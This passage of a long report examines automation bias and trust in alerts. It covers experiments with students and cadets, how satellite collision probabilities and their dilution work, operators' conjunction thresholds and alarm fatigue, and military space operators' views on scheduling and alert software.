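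The early failure also sharply reduced the students' trust. In the longer sessions, their trust ratings rose slowly over the next 15 or so correct diagnoses but never matched those of students who had seen no failure. The students who saw the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the other group, and kept this up throughout the session even as their trust recovered. An operator's stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully she checks it.

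In this experiment, more doubt made the students more accurate. The extra checks took only a few clicks, and the students did not take measurably longer to order repairs. The same caution could become undertrust if each check used scarce sensor time or a satellite had to move within hours, but the experiment included neither constraint.

Five of the 44 students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses then followed the wrong one, compared with six of the 44 who had seen five correct diagnoses. This is evidence against the idea that a good record quickly makes people careless, but with so few errors the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The longest session also lasted only two hours, while an analyst may use the same detector for years.

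The error rates vary too much to carry over to another setting. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues with similar tasks, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

### A survey of 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people decide whether an aircraft is hostile. They surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

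Participants looked at pictures of airplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. A guide showed how to tell from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look and part of the plane was hidden. In the last five rounds, one of the three features could be hidden completely.

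After giving a first answer, the person usually received advice from a teammate and could then keep the answer or change it. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the teammate as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. In about one round in nine, the person received no advice and the first answer was final.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it close to the right amount. The results fit this pattern. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the teammate's training also affected what people did.

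Horowitz and Kahn built their measure of background mostly from familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI) and experience (such as programming or using AI applications). Factual knowledge made up a fifth of it, and only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the knowledge questions correctly. The people at the upper end of the curve therefore mainly had a lot of contact with AI, and few of them could have said much about how it works. If the same curve applies to a particular product, an analyst would be most at risk a few weeks after starting to use it, but the survey measured background in AI generally.

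### Cadets and the public

The 2022 survey did not show whether soldiers would behave differently. Officers may rely on software because they have to decide fast and doubt their own judgment under pressure, or their training may make them more careful with it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same airplane task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who, to match the cadets, were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

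The main comparison used only the five easier test rounds, in which people could see enough of the plane to work out the answer. Each time someone changed an answer to agree with wrong AI advice, it counted as automation bias.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
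| Reported algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The two sets of percentages for wrong advice differ because they measure different things. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all easier rounds in which AI gave advice, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. A quick calculation supports this reading. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so the expected total is about 524 rounds. For the public, it is 1,560. Both are close to the totals that Kahn and colleagues used.

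The 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public come from a statistical model that covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background. About half of the advice was wrong, so these percentages are, as expected, roughly double those for all rounds. They are more useful for judging how often people follow a bad alert. The uncertainty is considerable, with 95% intervals of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, but the intervals do not overlap.

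Even these figures probably understate how persuasive the advice was. When the AI and the person's first answer were wrong in the same way, the person had no reason to change the answer, so the round did not count as automation bias. The fairest test would use only rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets would have followed the wrong advice in about 10% of such cases and members of the public in about 35%. These estimates are rough because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not, but they suggest that the gap between the groups is real and may be wider than reported.

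### The reported rate of algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. They conclude from this that people were far more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their aversion to algorithms.

The counts are weak evidence for that conclusion. If about half of the 516 cadet rounds (258) had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. The figure for the public is about the same. But Kahn and colleagues define following advice as changing an answer to match it. The totals suggest that they therefore counted a round as a rejection when someone was right from the start and kept the same answer after the AI agreed.

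There could be many of these rounds. If cadets were right at first 77% of the time, correct advice would have agreed with about 199 of their 258 first answers. That would leave 59 rounds in which correct advice differed from their first answer, with only about 30 real rejections. If the public was right at first 52% of the time, there would be roughly 300 real rejections in 380 such rounds. So cadets might have rejected needed advice about half of the time and the public about four times in five. These values depend on guesses about accuracy and shouldn't be taken literally, but they show that two groups with the same reported rate could have behaved quite differently, and that 45% is not a usable estimate of undertrust.

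Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that someone may keep an answer either because she distrusts the algorithm or because she is confident in what she saw. A person who can identify the plane has no reason to change her mind, whoever is advising her.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in technology and decision making may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but note that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that people in the public sample may have been guessing, and so had little reason to keep their answers when a teammate disagreed. In practice, they got only 52% right with two possible answers and no time limit, which is barely better than chance.

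The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have been incomplete. Background in AI and attitudes to it also made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that education about AI protected the cadets, because their extra knowledge of AI should then have explained some of the gap. It doesn't directly contradict Horowitz and Kahn's curve, because a model that assumes a straight-line effect can miss a curved one.

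The cadets and the comparison group differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended an American military academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. About 72% of the cadets were men, against 43% of the comparison group. The cadets took the survey at their course director's invitation, for a small amount of course credit, and may have tried harder. They also took it three years later, after chatbots had given many people a chance to see AI make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because recognizing an airplane doesn't depend on technical knowledge. That argument applies to participants' first answers, but the decision to accept an AI's correction could well depend on what people have learned about AI since 2022.

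The cadets responded more than the public to what the researchers told them about the source. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the teammate had supposedly had extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. For the public the two rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the advice came from AI or a human made little difference to either group. (The overall rates of change are uncertain, because the tables in *What is Human in Judgment?* give values about twice as high as those in the text, but in both the cadets changed their answers much less often.)

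Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to the description, but it was misleading, because both kinds of teammate were wrong about as often as they were right. The cadets got no feedback during the test rounds that would have shown them this. Analysts who receive threat scores are in a similar position when a vendor assures them that the software is well tested. They may reasonably trust it more because of that assurance and still be badly wrong about it.

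### From cadets to watch officers

Cadets are future officers with little operational experience. A watch officer in a space squadron has handled hundreds of alerts from the same system, knows how it usually behaves and will have to answer for a bad decision. That experience could make her more skeptical than a cadet or more complacent, and the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false message were very experienced.

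Recognizing an airplane is also much easier than judging a satellite's behavior. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analyzed, anyone could find the correct answer by comparing the picture with the guide. An analyst with good tracking data can check a maneuver flag in much the same way, but has no comparable reference for a threat score, which depends on what the foreign operator intends.

The airplane task could not produce omission errors either. People always gave an answer before any advice arrived, and when no advice came they had no chance to reconsider. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether cadets would notice a hostile event that the software failed to report. The best evidence on that still comes from Skitka's experiment with students monitoring gauges, where about one in every 17 events was unannounced, though a missed attack in orbit would be far rarer.

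Research on serving military personnel has concentrated on attitudes. Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) describes a conjoint experiment in the US military, a method in which people judge hypothetical cases whose features the researcher varies at random. Kahn and colleagues, summarizing this experiment and a study of cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow, report that respondents in some military samples trust AI in theory but take a "conservative" view of how forces should use and oversee it. That is encouraging, but a conjoint experiment measures which systems people say they would trust, not whether an officer who favors strict oversight would notice a wrong alert at the end of a busy shift. Many of Manzey's students carried out their checks faithfully and still missed information that was in front of them.

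## Operating records of how satellite operators handle conjunction alerts

Satellite operators have handled collision warnings for years, unlike the students, cadets and pilots in these experiments. Researchers could learn a lot from operators' records, but most operators keep the details private. The public evidence consists of official procedures, a survey, some counts of alerts and maneuvers, and a few incidents that operators have discussed openly. Interpreting this evidence requires understanding what a collision probability means, because an operator who ignores a low one may be acting sensibly or may have been misled by poor tracking.

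### How software estimates the probability

Two objects in low orbit usually pass each other so fast that software can treat their paths as straight lines. It then has to consider only a flat plane at right angles to their relative motion. On this plane, the software predicts that a piece of debris will pass at a distance d from the satellite. The standard deviation of that prediction, σ, combines the errors in both orbits. The objects collide if their centers come within a distance R, the sum of their radii. If the error is equally large in every direction, the probability of a collision is roughly:

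Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

This is the chance per square meter that the debris arrives where the satellite is, exp(−d² / 2σ²) / (2πσ²), multiplied by the area of the target, πR². The approximation works when R is much smaller than σ. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version in which the error can differ by direction.

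Suppose that R is 10 meters and the predicted miss distance is 200 meters. The probability then depends on how well the sensors have tracked the two objects:

| Tracking error (σ) | Collision probability | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | about 7 in a million | no |
| 100 m | about 7 in 10,000 | yes |
| 141 m | about 9 in 10,000 | yes |
| 500 m | about 2 in 10,000 | yes |
| 1,000 m | about 5 in 100,000 | no |

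If the position error is 50 meters, the operator has good reason to think the debris will miss, because it would have to be four standard deviations from its predicted position to hit. If the error is 1,000 meters, the collision probability is also below the usual threshold, but only because the debris could be almost anywhere within a couple of kilometers and the satellite fills very little of that area. Engineers call this effect dilution. A low probability can therefore mean that the satellite is safe or that the debris's position is too uncertain to tell.

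The collision probability is highest when the position uncertainty, σ, equals the miss distance, d, divided by √2, which is 141 meters here. *Operators' Requirements for SSA Services* (Alfano, Oltrogge and Arona, 2022) uses this peak to separate good data from diluted data ("SSA", or space situational awareness, is an older term for tracking objects in orbit). An operator can do the same by checking whether σ is more than about 0.7 times d. If it is, better tracking could raise the probability, so a low probability is weak evidence that the satellite is safe.

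In this example, the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 whenever the error is between about 65 and 690 meters. An operator who starts with an error of 1,000 meters and gets steadily better tracking will see the probability rise almost twentyfold before it falls, even if the predicted miss distance never changes. She might think the danger is growing when only the tracking has improved. In real events, the predicted miss distance also changes.

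If the stated error is accurate, a diluted probability is too, and about 1 in 20,000 passes like the last one in the table will end in a collision. An operator who stays put for one such pass accepts a small risk, but there may be a great many such passes. In an invented example, an operator has one pass at 1 in 1,000 and a thousand poorly tracked passes at 1 in 20,000. If she moves only for the first, she avoids a risk of 0.1% and accepts a combined risk of about 5%.

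Object size also matters, because doubling R quadruples the probability. Software commonly encloses each satellite in a sphere, which overstates the satellite's size unless it is round. Alfano and colleagues give the example of a satellite that fits in a box 13 meters long, 4.3 meters wide and 1.6 meters high. The sphere around it covers 149 square meters on the encounter plane, while the box covers 60 at most. In January 2020, successive warnings predicted that two dead satellites, IRAS and GGSE-4, would pass within 20 meters of each other. GGSE-4 was a thin object about 18 meters long, so its sphere was mostly empty space. Neither satellite could maneuver, and they passed without colliding.

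### From messages to maneuvers

*Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026) reports that a typical satellite in low orbit may be the subject of hundreds of CDMs a week. Automatic filters discard most of these, leaving people to assess about two alerts per satellite per week. The European Space Agency makes roughly one avoidance maneuver per satellite per year. By these figures, people assess about 100 alerts for every one that leads to a maneuver. Luna and colleagues take the numbers from other sources and elsewhere mention about 30 close alerts a year for an average satellite, so the true ratio may be nearer 30 to 1. At either ratio, an operator who expects the next alert to need no maneuver will nearly always be right.

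Counting messages overstates the number of dangers because operators get repeated updates on the same close approach. Ferrara and colleagues describe updates arriving about every eight hours, so operators who follow one close approach for five days get about 15 messages.

Most of the 308,984 events that the US military provided data on in 2017 were probably never dangerous. *Alarm Fatigue as an Operational Safety Concern for Space Traffic Controllers* (Wiley, Roy and Anderson, 2020) gives that total and also states that the US network warns operators only when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000. The two statements can't describe the same warnings. If every event had carried that probability, about 31 would have ended in a collision unless a satellite was moved, and far fewer collisions than that happen in a year, even among dead satellites, which can't move. According to NASA's handbook,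 the distances used for screening are often much larger than those that pose a real threat.

The number of alerts can also jump. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, Cosmos 1408, in a missile test. *Close Encounters of the LEO Kind* (Rao, 2023), a draft economics paper, describes the "squalls" that followed, when monitoring services predicted up to thousands of new close approaches a day between the fragments and active satellites. The squalls began in early February 2022, peaked in early April and returned about every six months. They added the most work for operators without automated maneuvering.

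### The thresholds operators use

NASA's collision probability threshold of 1 in 10,000 partly reflects workload. According to NASA's handbook, the right value depends on how much risk operators will tolerate and how many conjunctions they can handle. Operators with too many can rank them by how much debris a collision would create, and use a threshold of 1 in 1,000 for those that would produce few fragments, perhaps fewer than 50. When a satellite moves, NASA wants the probability cut by a factor of about 30, to roughly 3 in a million, because larger reductions add little to safety over the satellite's lifetime.

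Other operators use quite different rules. The Space Data Association, a group of satellite operators that pool their orbital data, asked its members how they respond to conjunctions. Thirteen operators of satellites in geostationary orbit and seven in low orbit replied, and between them they ran 594 satellites. Alfano and colleagues report their answers:

| | Geostationary orbit | Low orbit |
|---|---|---|
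| Miss distance that prompts closer analysis | 1 to 15 km, median 5 km | mostly 100 m to 1 km |
| Probability that prompts closer analysis | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 | mostly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Preferred time for a maneuver before closest approach | usually 0.5 to 2.5 days | mostly about 3 days |
| Time needed from emergency notice to maneuver | 3 to 36 hours | 12 hours or less |

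Every operator in low orbit who responded watched the collision probability. Some geostationary operators watched only the miss distance, partly because the military's messages for that orbit have not historically included a probability. (Alfano and colleagues give the median probability threshold in low orbit as 1 in 100,000, but the seven values they list have a median of 1 in 10,000.)

Distance rules are simple, but they require many more maneuvers when tracking is poor, because the number of passes inside a circle grows with the square of its radius. If operators set their safety distance to match the accuracy of their data, one with data accurate to 7 kilometers would have to maneuver about 5,000 times as often as one with data accurate to 100 meters.

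Operators use the thresholds in the table to decide when to examine a pass more closely, and many of these examinations end without a maneuver. Some operators in low orbit begin their analysis at a lower collision probability than the one they aim for after a maneuver. They evidently study passes they would accept without maneuvering, which looks like deliberate triage.

Alfano and colleagues attribute the differences in reaction time mainly to staffing, since some teams are on call day and night and others work office hours. A long delay is therefore not necessarily a sign of alarm fatigue. If an alert reaches an office-hours team on a Saturday, for example, the maneuver might come 36 hours later because nobody was at work.

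The survey covered only members of one association, and it records their stated rules, so it can't show how often they follow them. But it confirms that operators have no shared view of what is safe. Governments sometimes disagree too. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes an encounter that China and the United States judged differently. Two operators could therefore treat the same alert in opposite ways without either trusting the software too much or too little.

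### Whether the data can support the thresholds

Alfano and colleagues also calculated how accurate tracking must be for a low probability to indicate safety. For a combined radius of 1 meter, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and an error region three times as long as it is wide, the error in each object's position at closest approach must be no more than about 53 meters along the longer axis. If the error is larger, a pass that deserves a maneuver might fall below the threshold through dilution alone.

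Tracking is often less accurate than this. In an experiment with 17 spacecraft, the more accurate of two kinds of orbital data was typically off by 120 to 150 meters in low orbit one day after the orbit fit, and the other kind by 600 to 900 meters. The better data would be accurate enough for larger objects, since the limit rises to 263 meters for a combined radius of 5 meters. But most of the low-orbit operators prefer to maneuver three days ahead. This requires a starting orbit about twice as accurate as a one-day forecast does, according to a rule of thumb that Alfano and colleagues give for an altitude of 600 kilometers.

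COMSPOC, a company that sells orbital tracking software and analysis, has estimated how much this matters. It modeled objects in orbit, with sizes from several databases, and calculated what share of the collision risk operators would remove if they acted at a given threshold. SpaceNews' *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk* reported the results in April 2026, when COMSPOC presented them at a conference in Madrid:

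| Threshold for action | Risk removed with current tracking | Risk removed with tracking ten times as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | about 75% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 75% | 92% |

The invented example of the thousand poorly tracked passes shows how the first figure could arise. If tracking is poor, most of the risk lies in a large number of passes that each look fairly safe, and operators using a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not maneuver for any of them. Better tracking would concentrate the risk in a few passes that clearly need a maneuver. A stricter threshold would catch more of the doubtful passes, but it would also give operators many more conjunctions to handle. Daniel Oltrogge, COMSPOC's chief scientist, told SpaceNews that a really strict threshold would "flood their system".

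Oltrogge writes in *The confidence deficit in space* that typical operators leave 93% of the risk in place and that their safety so far has mostly been luck. This could easily mislead readers, because the percentage doesn't show how large the total risk is. An operator could remove only 7% of her risk and still be very unlikely to lose a satellite. The estimate also depends on the sizes and tracking errors used in the model, and COMSPOC would profit if operators bought better data. Oltrogge's own figure varies somewhat with the assumptions. In Kratos' *The growing gap between orbital data collection and data confidence*, he says that operators who use free public data and loose thresholds remove less than 10% of the risk, and even less in some scenarios.

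The 7% figure describes what a threshold would achieve with the data available. It isn't evidence that operators ignore alerts, and Oltrogge says readers shouldn't take it as a failure by operators. It does point to the mistake of treating every pass with a collision probability below 1 in 10,000 as safe, because bad tracking may be the reason there was no alarm. If COMSPOC is even roughly right, trusting low probabilities too much leaves more risk in place than occasionally refusing to move.

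### Fatigue or triage

Some operators decline to move their satellites even when the estimated collision probability is high. Moriba Jah, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who has worked on navigation for NASA spacecraft, writes in Aerospace America that some choose to stay put after an alarm partly because nothing bad has happened to them so far. He blames false positives, which he thinks desensitize operators and make warnings easy to ignore. Wiley and colleagues also say that operators sometimes choose not to respond. They reviewed research on conjunction alerts and on alarm fatigue in medicine and other industries, and concluded that satellite operators are very likely to develop alarm fatigue.

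Neither source measured what operators did. Wiley and colleagues argue by analogy that alarm fatigue is common where false alarms are frequent and a missed alarm is costly, as in conjunction monitoring. That is a good reason to look for fatigue among satellite operators, but it isn't evidence that they have it. Jah knows the field well, but he doesn't say how many operators choose not to maneuver, at what collision probability, or what they check before deciding.

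Jah's term "false positive" is also imprecise, since a safe pass doesn't show that an alert was wrong. An operator who dismisses an alert for a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision because her own threshold is higher has made a choice about risk. But a record without collisions shouldn't reassure her much, because she could ignore 100 such alerts and still have about a 90% chance of no collision.

Some refusals to maneuver are correct because the tracking is too poor to act on. Under NASA's handbook, an event generally falls in this group when the software has projected an object's orbit over a longer period than the tracking data covers. Occasionally a message has no error estimate for one of the objects, so nobody can calculate the probability of a collision. An outsider who saw only the alert and the lack of a maneuver could not tell whether the operator had run these checks or had stopped reading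 the messages.

Air traffic control has better records, because researchers can compare each alert with the radar tracks and with what the controller did. Software warns controllers when two aircraft may soon pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 of these alerts to see whether false ones produced a "cry wolf" effect. About 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centers. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at the centers with more false ones, but they showed no sign of ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

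This result suggests that frequent false alerts don't inevitably cause fatigue. The controllers apparently told true alerts from false ones, which they could do because they were watching the same aircraft on radar. A satellite operator knows her own satellite's position well but usually has no independent tracking of the debris. A larger share of her alerts also need no action, perhaps 97% to 99% on the figures above. The air traffic records therefore can't rule out fatigue among satellite operators, but they suggest that independent tracking might protect against it. That would be a reason to buy commercial data even where the military's is free.

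The squalls of 2022 could provide a direct test. Researchers could compare how quickly operators dealt with alerts about unrelated debris before and during a squall, at the same collision probability and the same time before closest approach. Slower responses during a squall might only mean that operators had more to read, so responses that stayed slow after the volume fell would be stronger evidence. Such a study would need operators' logs, but many operators treat their maneuver data as proprietary, according to Luna and colleagues. ESA released an anonymized set of CDMs in 2019, but these messages don't record how operators responded to the warnings.

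### Aeolus and Starlink

On 2 September 2019, ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first internet satellites. Luna and colleagues describe the event as a near miss in which poor communication left ESA to maneuver, but the two operators' own accounts are more complicated.

ESA said its debris team contacted SpaceX several days before the close approach between Aeolus and a Starlink satellite, and SpaceX replied that it had no plans to move its satellite. The collision probability later rose past ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so ESA raised Aeolus's orbit about half a revolution before the two satellites would have met. ESA also said the early exchange helped because it knew the Starlink satellite would stay on its predicted path, and could plan a maneuver without the risk that both satellites would move in the same direction.

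SpaceX said it last emailed the Aeolus team on 28 August, when the collision probability was about 1 in 50,000 and both sides thought a maneuver unnecessary. Updates from the US Air Force then raised the figure to about 1 in 590. According to SpaceX, a bug in its on-call paging system kept its operator from seeing the messages about this increase. The company said it would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move if the operator had seen them.

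By these accounts, nobody ignored a high-probability alert. Leaving the satellite alone on 28 August was sound, since a risk of 1 in 50,000 was well below the usual threshold. The failure came later, when the risk rose about 75-fold and the update did not reach one of the two people who needed it. An operator who hears nothing more about a minor alert will naturally assume it has stayed minor. SpaceX did not say whether its operator assumed this, but the operator could not have told from the pager's silence alone whether the risk had faded or the pager had failed.

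The increase also shows why a single early reading is a poor basis for closing a case. The probability might have risen because better tracking ended dilution, or because the predicted miss distance changed. The published probabilities aren't enough to tell which, because neither operator gave the miss distance and tracking error behind each figure.

### Automated avoidance and the work left to people

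SpaceX leaves most of these decisions to software, so it can use a threshold that would overwhelm a human team. Luna and colleagues report that Starlink began with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 and later moved to 1 in a million, which led to about 50,000 avoidance maneuvers in six months. They put this at about 14 per satellite, which would imply a fleet of about 3,600. That seems too small, but even half the reported rate would be many times ESA's one maneuver a year.

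At a threshold of 1 in a million, every pass in the worked example leads to a maneuver, from the well-tracked one to the badly tracked one. This is a crude answer to dilution, because the satellite moves whether the probability is low for a good reason or a bad one. It uses fuel, but people don't have to work out which reason applies. SpaceX also has much more accurate positions for its own satellites than standard tracking provides, which reduces part of the error.

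Oltrogge told SpaceNews that Starlink's approach is effective, given its lack of collisions. The maneuver count gives some reason for caution about that argument. If the collision probability had been 1 in a million for each of the 50,000 maneuvers, they would have prevented an expected 0.05 collisions in six months, or one in ten years. The real average must be higher because some passes were well above the threshold. At an average of 1 in 100,000, the maneuvers would have prevented an expected one collision a year. At 1 in a million, a few years without a collision would be unsurprising even if no satellite had moved.

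Automation does not help an operator whose satellites can barely move. Planet, which runs a large fleet of small imaging satellites, has steered many of them by drag. Turning a satellite changes how much thin air it meets, which slowly shifts its position. According to Alfano and colleagues, operators who use this method often have to interrupt a satellite's mission for several days, and so tend to accept more risk. One of them, unnamed in the survey, reported a collision probability threshold of 1 in 100. By the simple formula, a pass with a combined radius of 1 meter can reach that probability only if the predicted miss distance is about 6 meters or less. An operator with that threshold will therefore almost never move a satellite, however carefully she reads her alerts.

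NASA's handbook warns that a satellite that plans and carries out its own maneuvers may move before anybody has checked the new path or told the owners of nearby satellites. Some operators have their software check a planned maneuver against a large batch of existing CDMs. This works for debris but can fail for another active satellite, whose own software may be planning a maneuver at the same time. The handbook recommends that operators send planned maneuvers to the screening service in time for a check, and preferably publish them. Luna and colleagues report that SpaceX has published Starlink's predicted paths since 2021, but that there are no formal right-of-way rules and operators often coordinate by email.

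Software may eventually also decide when to move. Ferrara and colleagues trained a program on past conjunction data messages to decide whether to maneuver early, when a maneuver needs less fuel, or wait for better data. On simulated events it used less fuel than a rule of always deciding 24 hours ahead. On real past events it used less fuel per maneuver but more in total, so it must have maneuvered more often. Someone still has to decide before the program runs whether the fuel saved on each maneuver is worth the extra maneuvers, which depends on what the operator values.

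For NASA's own satellites, people are much more involved in each decision. Newman (2026), in *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft*, explains that the people running each of about 80 spacecraft must decide whether to start planning a maneuver and later whether to carry it out. She notes that every event is unique and that the "automated system still requires manual analysis", including a check on whether the data are good enough to act on. That check is feasible for 80 spacecraft, but at Starlink's rate of about 270 maneuvers a day, a person could examine at most a sample. That person's main tasks would be to set the threshold, watch for failures in the data or the software, and answer when another operator calls.

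## Interviews and trials with military space operators

Military analysts who watch foreign satellites leave even fewer public records than operators who steer satellites away from debris. But researchers have interviewed some of these analysts about a new telescope scheduler, watched others work through simulated crises, and built two experimental displays for their work. These studies represent the people who receive maneuver flags and threat warnings better than any experiment with students or cadets. They mostly cover what operators want from software, with much less on what operators do when the software is wrong.

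### Maneuver flags in noisy data

*Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with current and future users of MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the Space Force. An operator gives MACHINA an objective, such as tracking a particular satellite, with a priority and a start and end time. The software turns the objective into requests for individual telescopes and schedules them. MACHINA was still in beta, so the interviewees were partly commenting on features that did not exist yet.

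Three participants tested new MACHINA features on telescopes in Hawaii, Colorado and elsewhere. Another was a GEODSS operator with 40 years of experience. GEODSS is a global network of telescopes that tracks objects in high orbits. The rest belonged to a detachment of the 18th Space Defense Squadron that monitors known threats and looks for new ones. There are four of them in the text, for a total of eight participants, but three in the table of participants, for a total of seven. The researchers apparently interviewed three people individually and four from the detachment as a group, which may explain the mismatch.

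Each interview lasted an hour. The researchers asked interviewees about times they had to improvise, what history they needed to predict a satellite's next move, and whether they set automatic alerts. At least two researchers then independently read the notes from each interview and picked out "cognitive requirements", the mental tasks that the person and the software have to manage together. They found 22 and published seven as examples.

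One of the seven is noticing real maneuvers in noisy data. An interviewee wanted automatic maneuver detection and warned that the current system "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap". Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that MACHINA should detect maneuvers, show the direction of the burn and any nearby objects, and suggest schedule changes so the telescopes don't lose the satellite.

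The worry about swapped objects arises because maneuver detectors look for gaps between predicted and observed positions. Suppose two satellites in geostationary orbit are 20 kilometers apart and go unobserved for 12 hours. They could swap places in that time by drifting at less than half a meter per second. If they do, then when observations resume, two points of light appear almost exactly where the software predicted, so it flags nothing and gives each satellite the other's name.

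An analyst who then assumes that neither satellite has moved makes an omission error. Checking the positions will not reveal it, because they are consistent with the software's output. Skitka's students could always find a missed event by looking at the gauges, but this analyst would need different evidence, such as a change in each object's brightness pattern, and a reason to ask for it.

Another interviewee wanted AI to reduce the number of observations needed for each object. This is sensible when telescope time is scarce, but it conflicts with the worry about swaps, since fewer observations can mean longer gaps between them. If software reports high confidence after fewer observations, the analyst also has less data to check it against.

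### Alerts about missing observations

During the group session, members of the detachment drew the display they wanted on a whiteboard. It had a timeline for each object, with successful observations in green and missed ones in red. Telescopes routinely miss observations, and most of these can wait for the next scheduled attempt. The operators therefore wanted to mark certain observations as critical and receive an alert when one of those failed. Fitzgerald and colleagues add that an alert might also be useful after telescopes miss several observations of an object in a row.

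This display would help analysts decide how much to rely on a maneuver detector, because a row of red marks would show that the lack of an alert means little. Users apparently can't tell this easily now. One complained that "75 of those fails", presumably meaning 75% of failed observations, happen for reasons that are not obvious to users.

Letting operators choose their alerts should also limit alarm fatigue, because they would not get an alert for every cloudy night. But they would then have to guess correctly which objects are dangerous. A satellite that nobody had marked could go unseen for days without an alert.

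### Keeping priorities in human hands

The interviewees did not want software to decide which objects matter most. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one said. Another wanted a person to approve each schedule before it ran. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that people may know about a political event or a change in the commander's intent that MACHINA does not account for.

This is a good reason, because an analyst may learn of a crisis long before anyone updates the software. But human priorities can also be self-reinforcing. If telescopes observe a suspect satellite ten times as often as others, they will detect more of its small maneuvers, and it will seem more active than satellites that maneuver just as much. An analyst who forgets why it was observed more often may take this as confirmation of her suspicion.

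Someone who wants the final say may not use it carefully. Students in Manzey's experiments also had the final say, and some approved a wrong diagnosis after opening all the evidence against it. The interviews can't show whether space operators would do the same, because nobody gave the operators a wrong flag to judge. The interviews are a good source of failure modes that an outsider might never think of, such as the swap. But they covered only seven or eight people, three of whom tested MACHINA as part of their work, so they can't show how common any opinion is among analysts.

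### Simulated crises in the Hallmark program

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the Hallmark program from 2015 to 2020 to develop software for commanding space operations. According to DARPA's *Hallmark Transitions Key Strategies for Space Situational Awareness, Management* (2020), some tools used machine learning to detect threats and raise alerts, others fused the alerts into one picture, and others suggested responses. Volunteer space operators tried the tools in three-month cycles on two testbeds, one built by Ball Aerospace and one by BAE Systems.

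Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020) describe these trials in more detail in *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*. Their employer, MITRE, supported the program from the start. Each cycle included a week-long event at each testbed, where operators staffed a simulated operations floor and worked through scripted scenarios. SatNews (2019) reports that Ball completed five such events in Phase 1 and was to run three more in Phase 2. If BAE kept the same pace, operators spent about ten weeks on simulated operations in Phase 1.

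The observers' most relevant finding was that operators could not tell how old the data behind one tool's results were, or whether the results were still valid. In one case a satellite had recently maneuvered, and the team did not know which orbit the software had used to check for conjunctions. An intelligence lead worried that he might be making decisions with stale data. The evaluators listed the need to see the age of data as a high priority.

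These operators had a sound, specific reason for their skepticism, since a conjunction estimate based on the orbit from before a maneuver may be worthless.

But their comments can't show how often operators accepted stale results. Observers write down the questions operators ask when they doubt a result, but an operator who trusts the same result may say nothing, so a list of complaints will contain many more examples of doubt than of automation bias. To find the unreported cases, the evaluators would have had to compare each decision with the age of the data behind it.

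In the proof-of-concept phase, the evaluators merged the simulation's event log with their own notes in a spreadsheet, so that they could follow what happened in the simulation alongside what operators did. They used the spreadsheet to trace the flow of information through one 23-minute stretch of a scenario. The same method could have pinpointed when a team began to believe something false, if the evaluators had looked for that.

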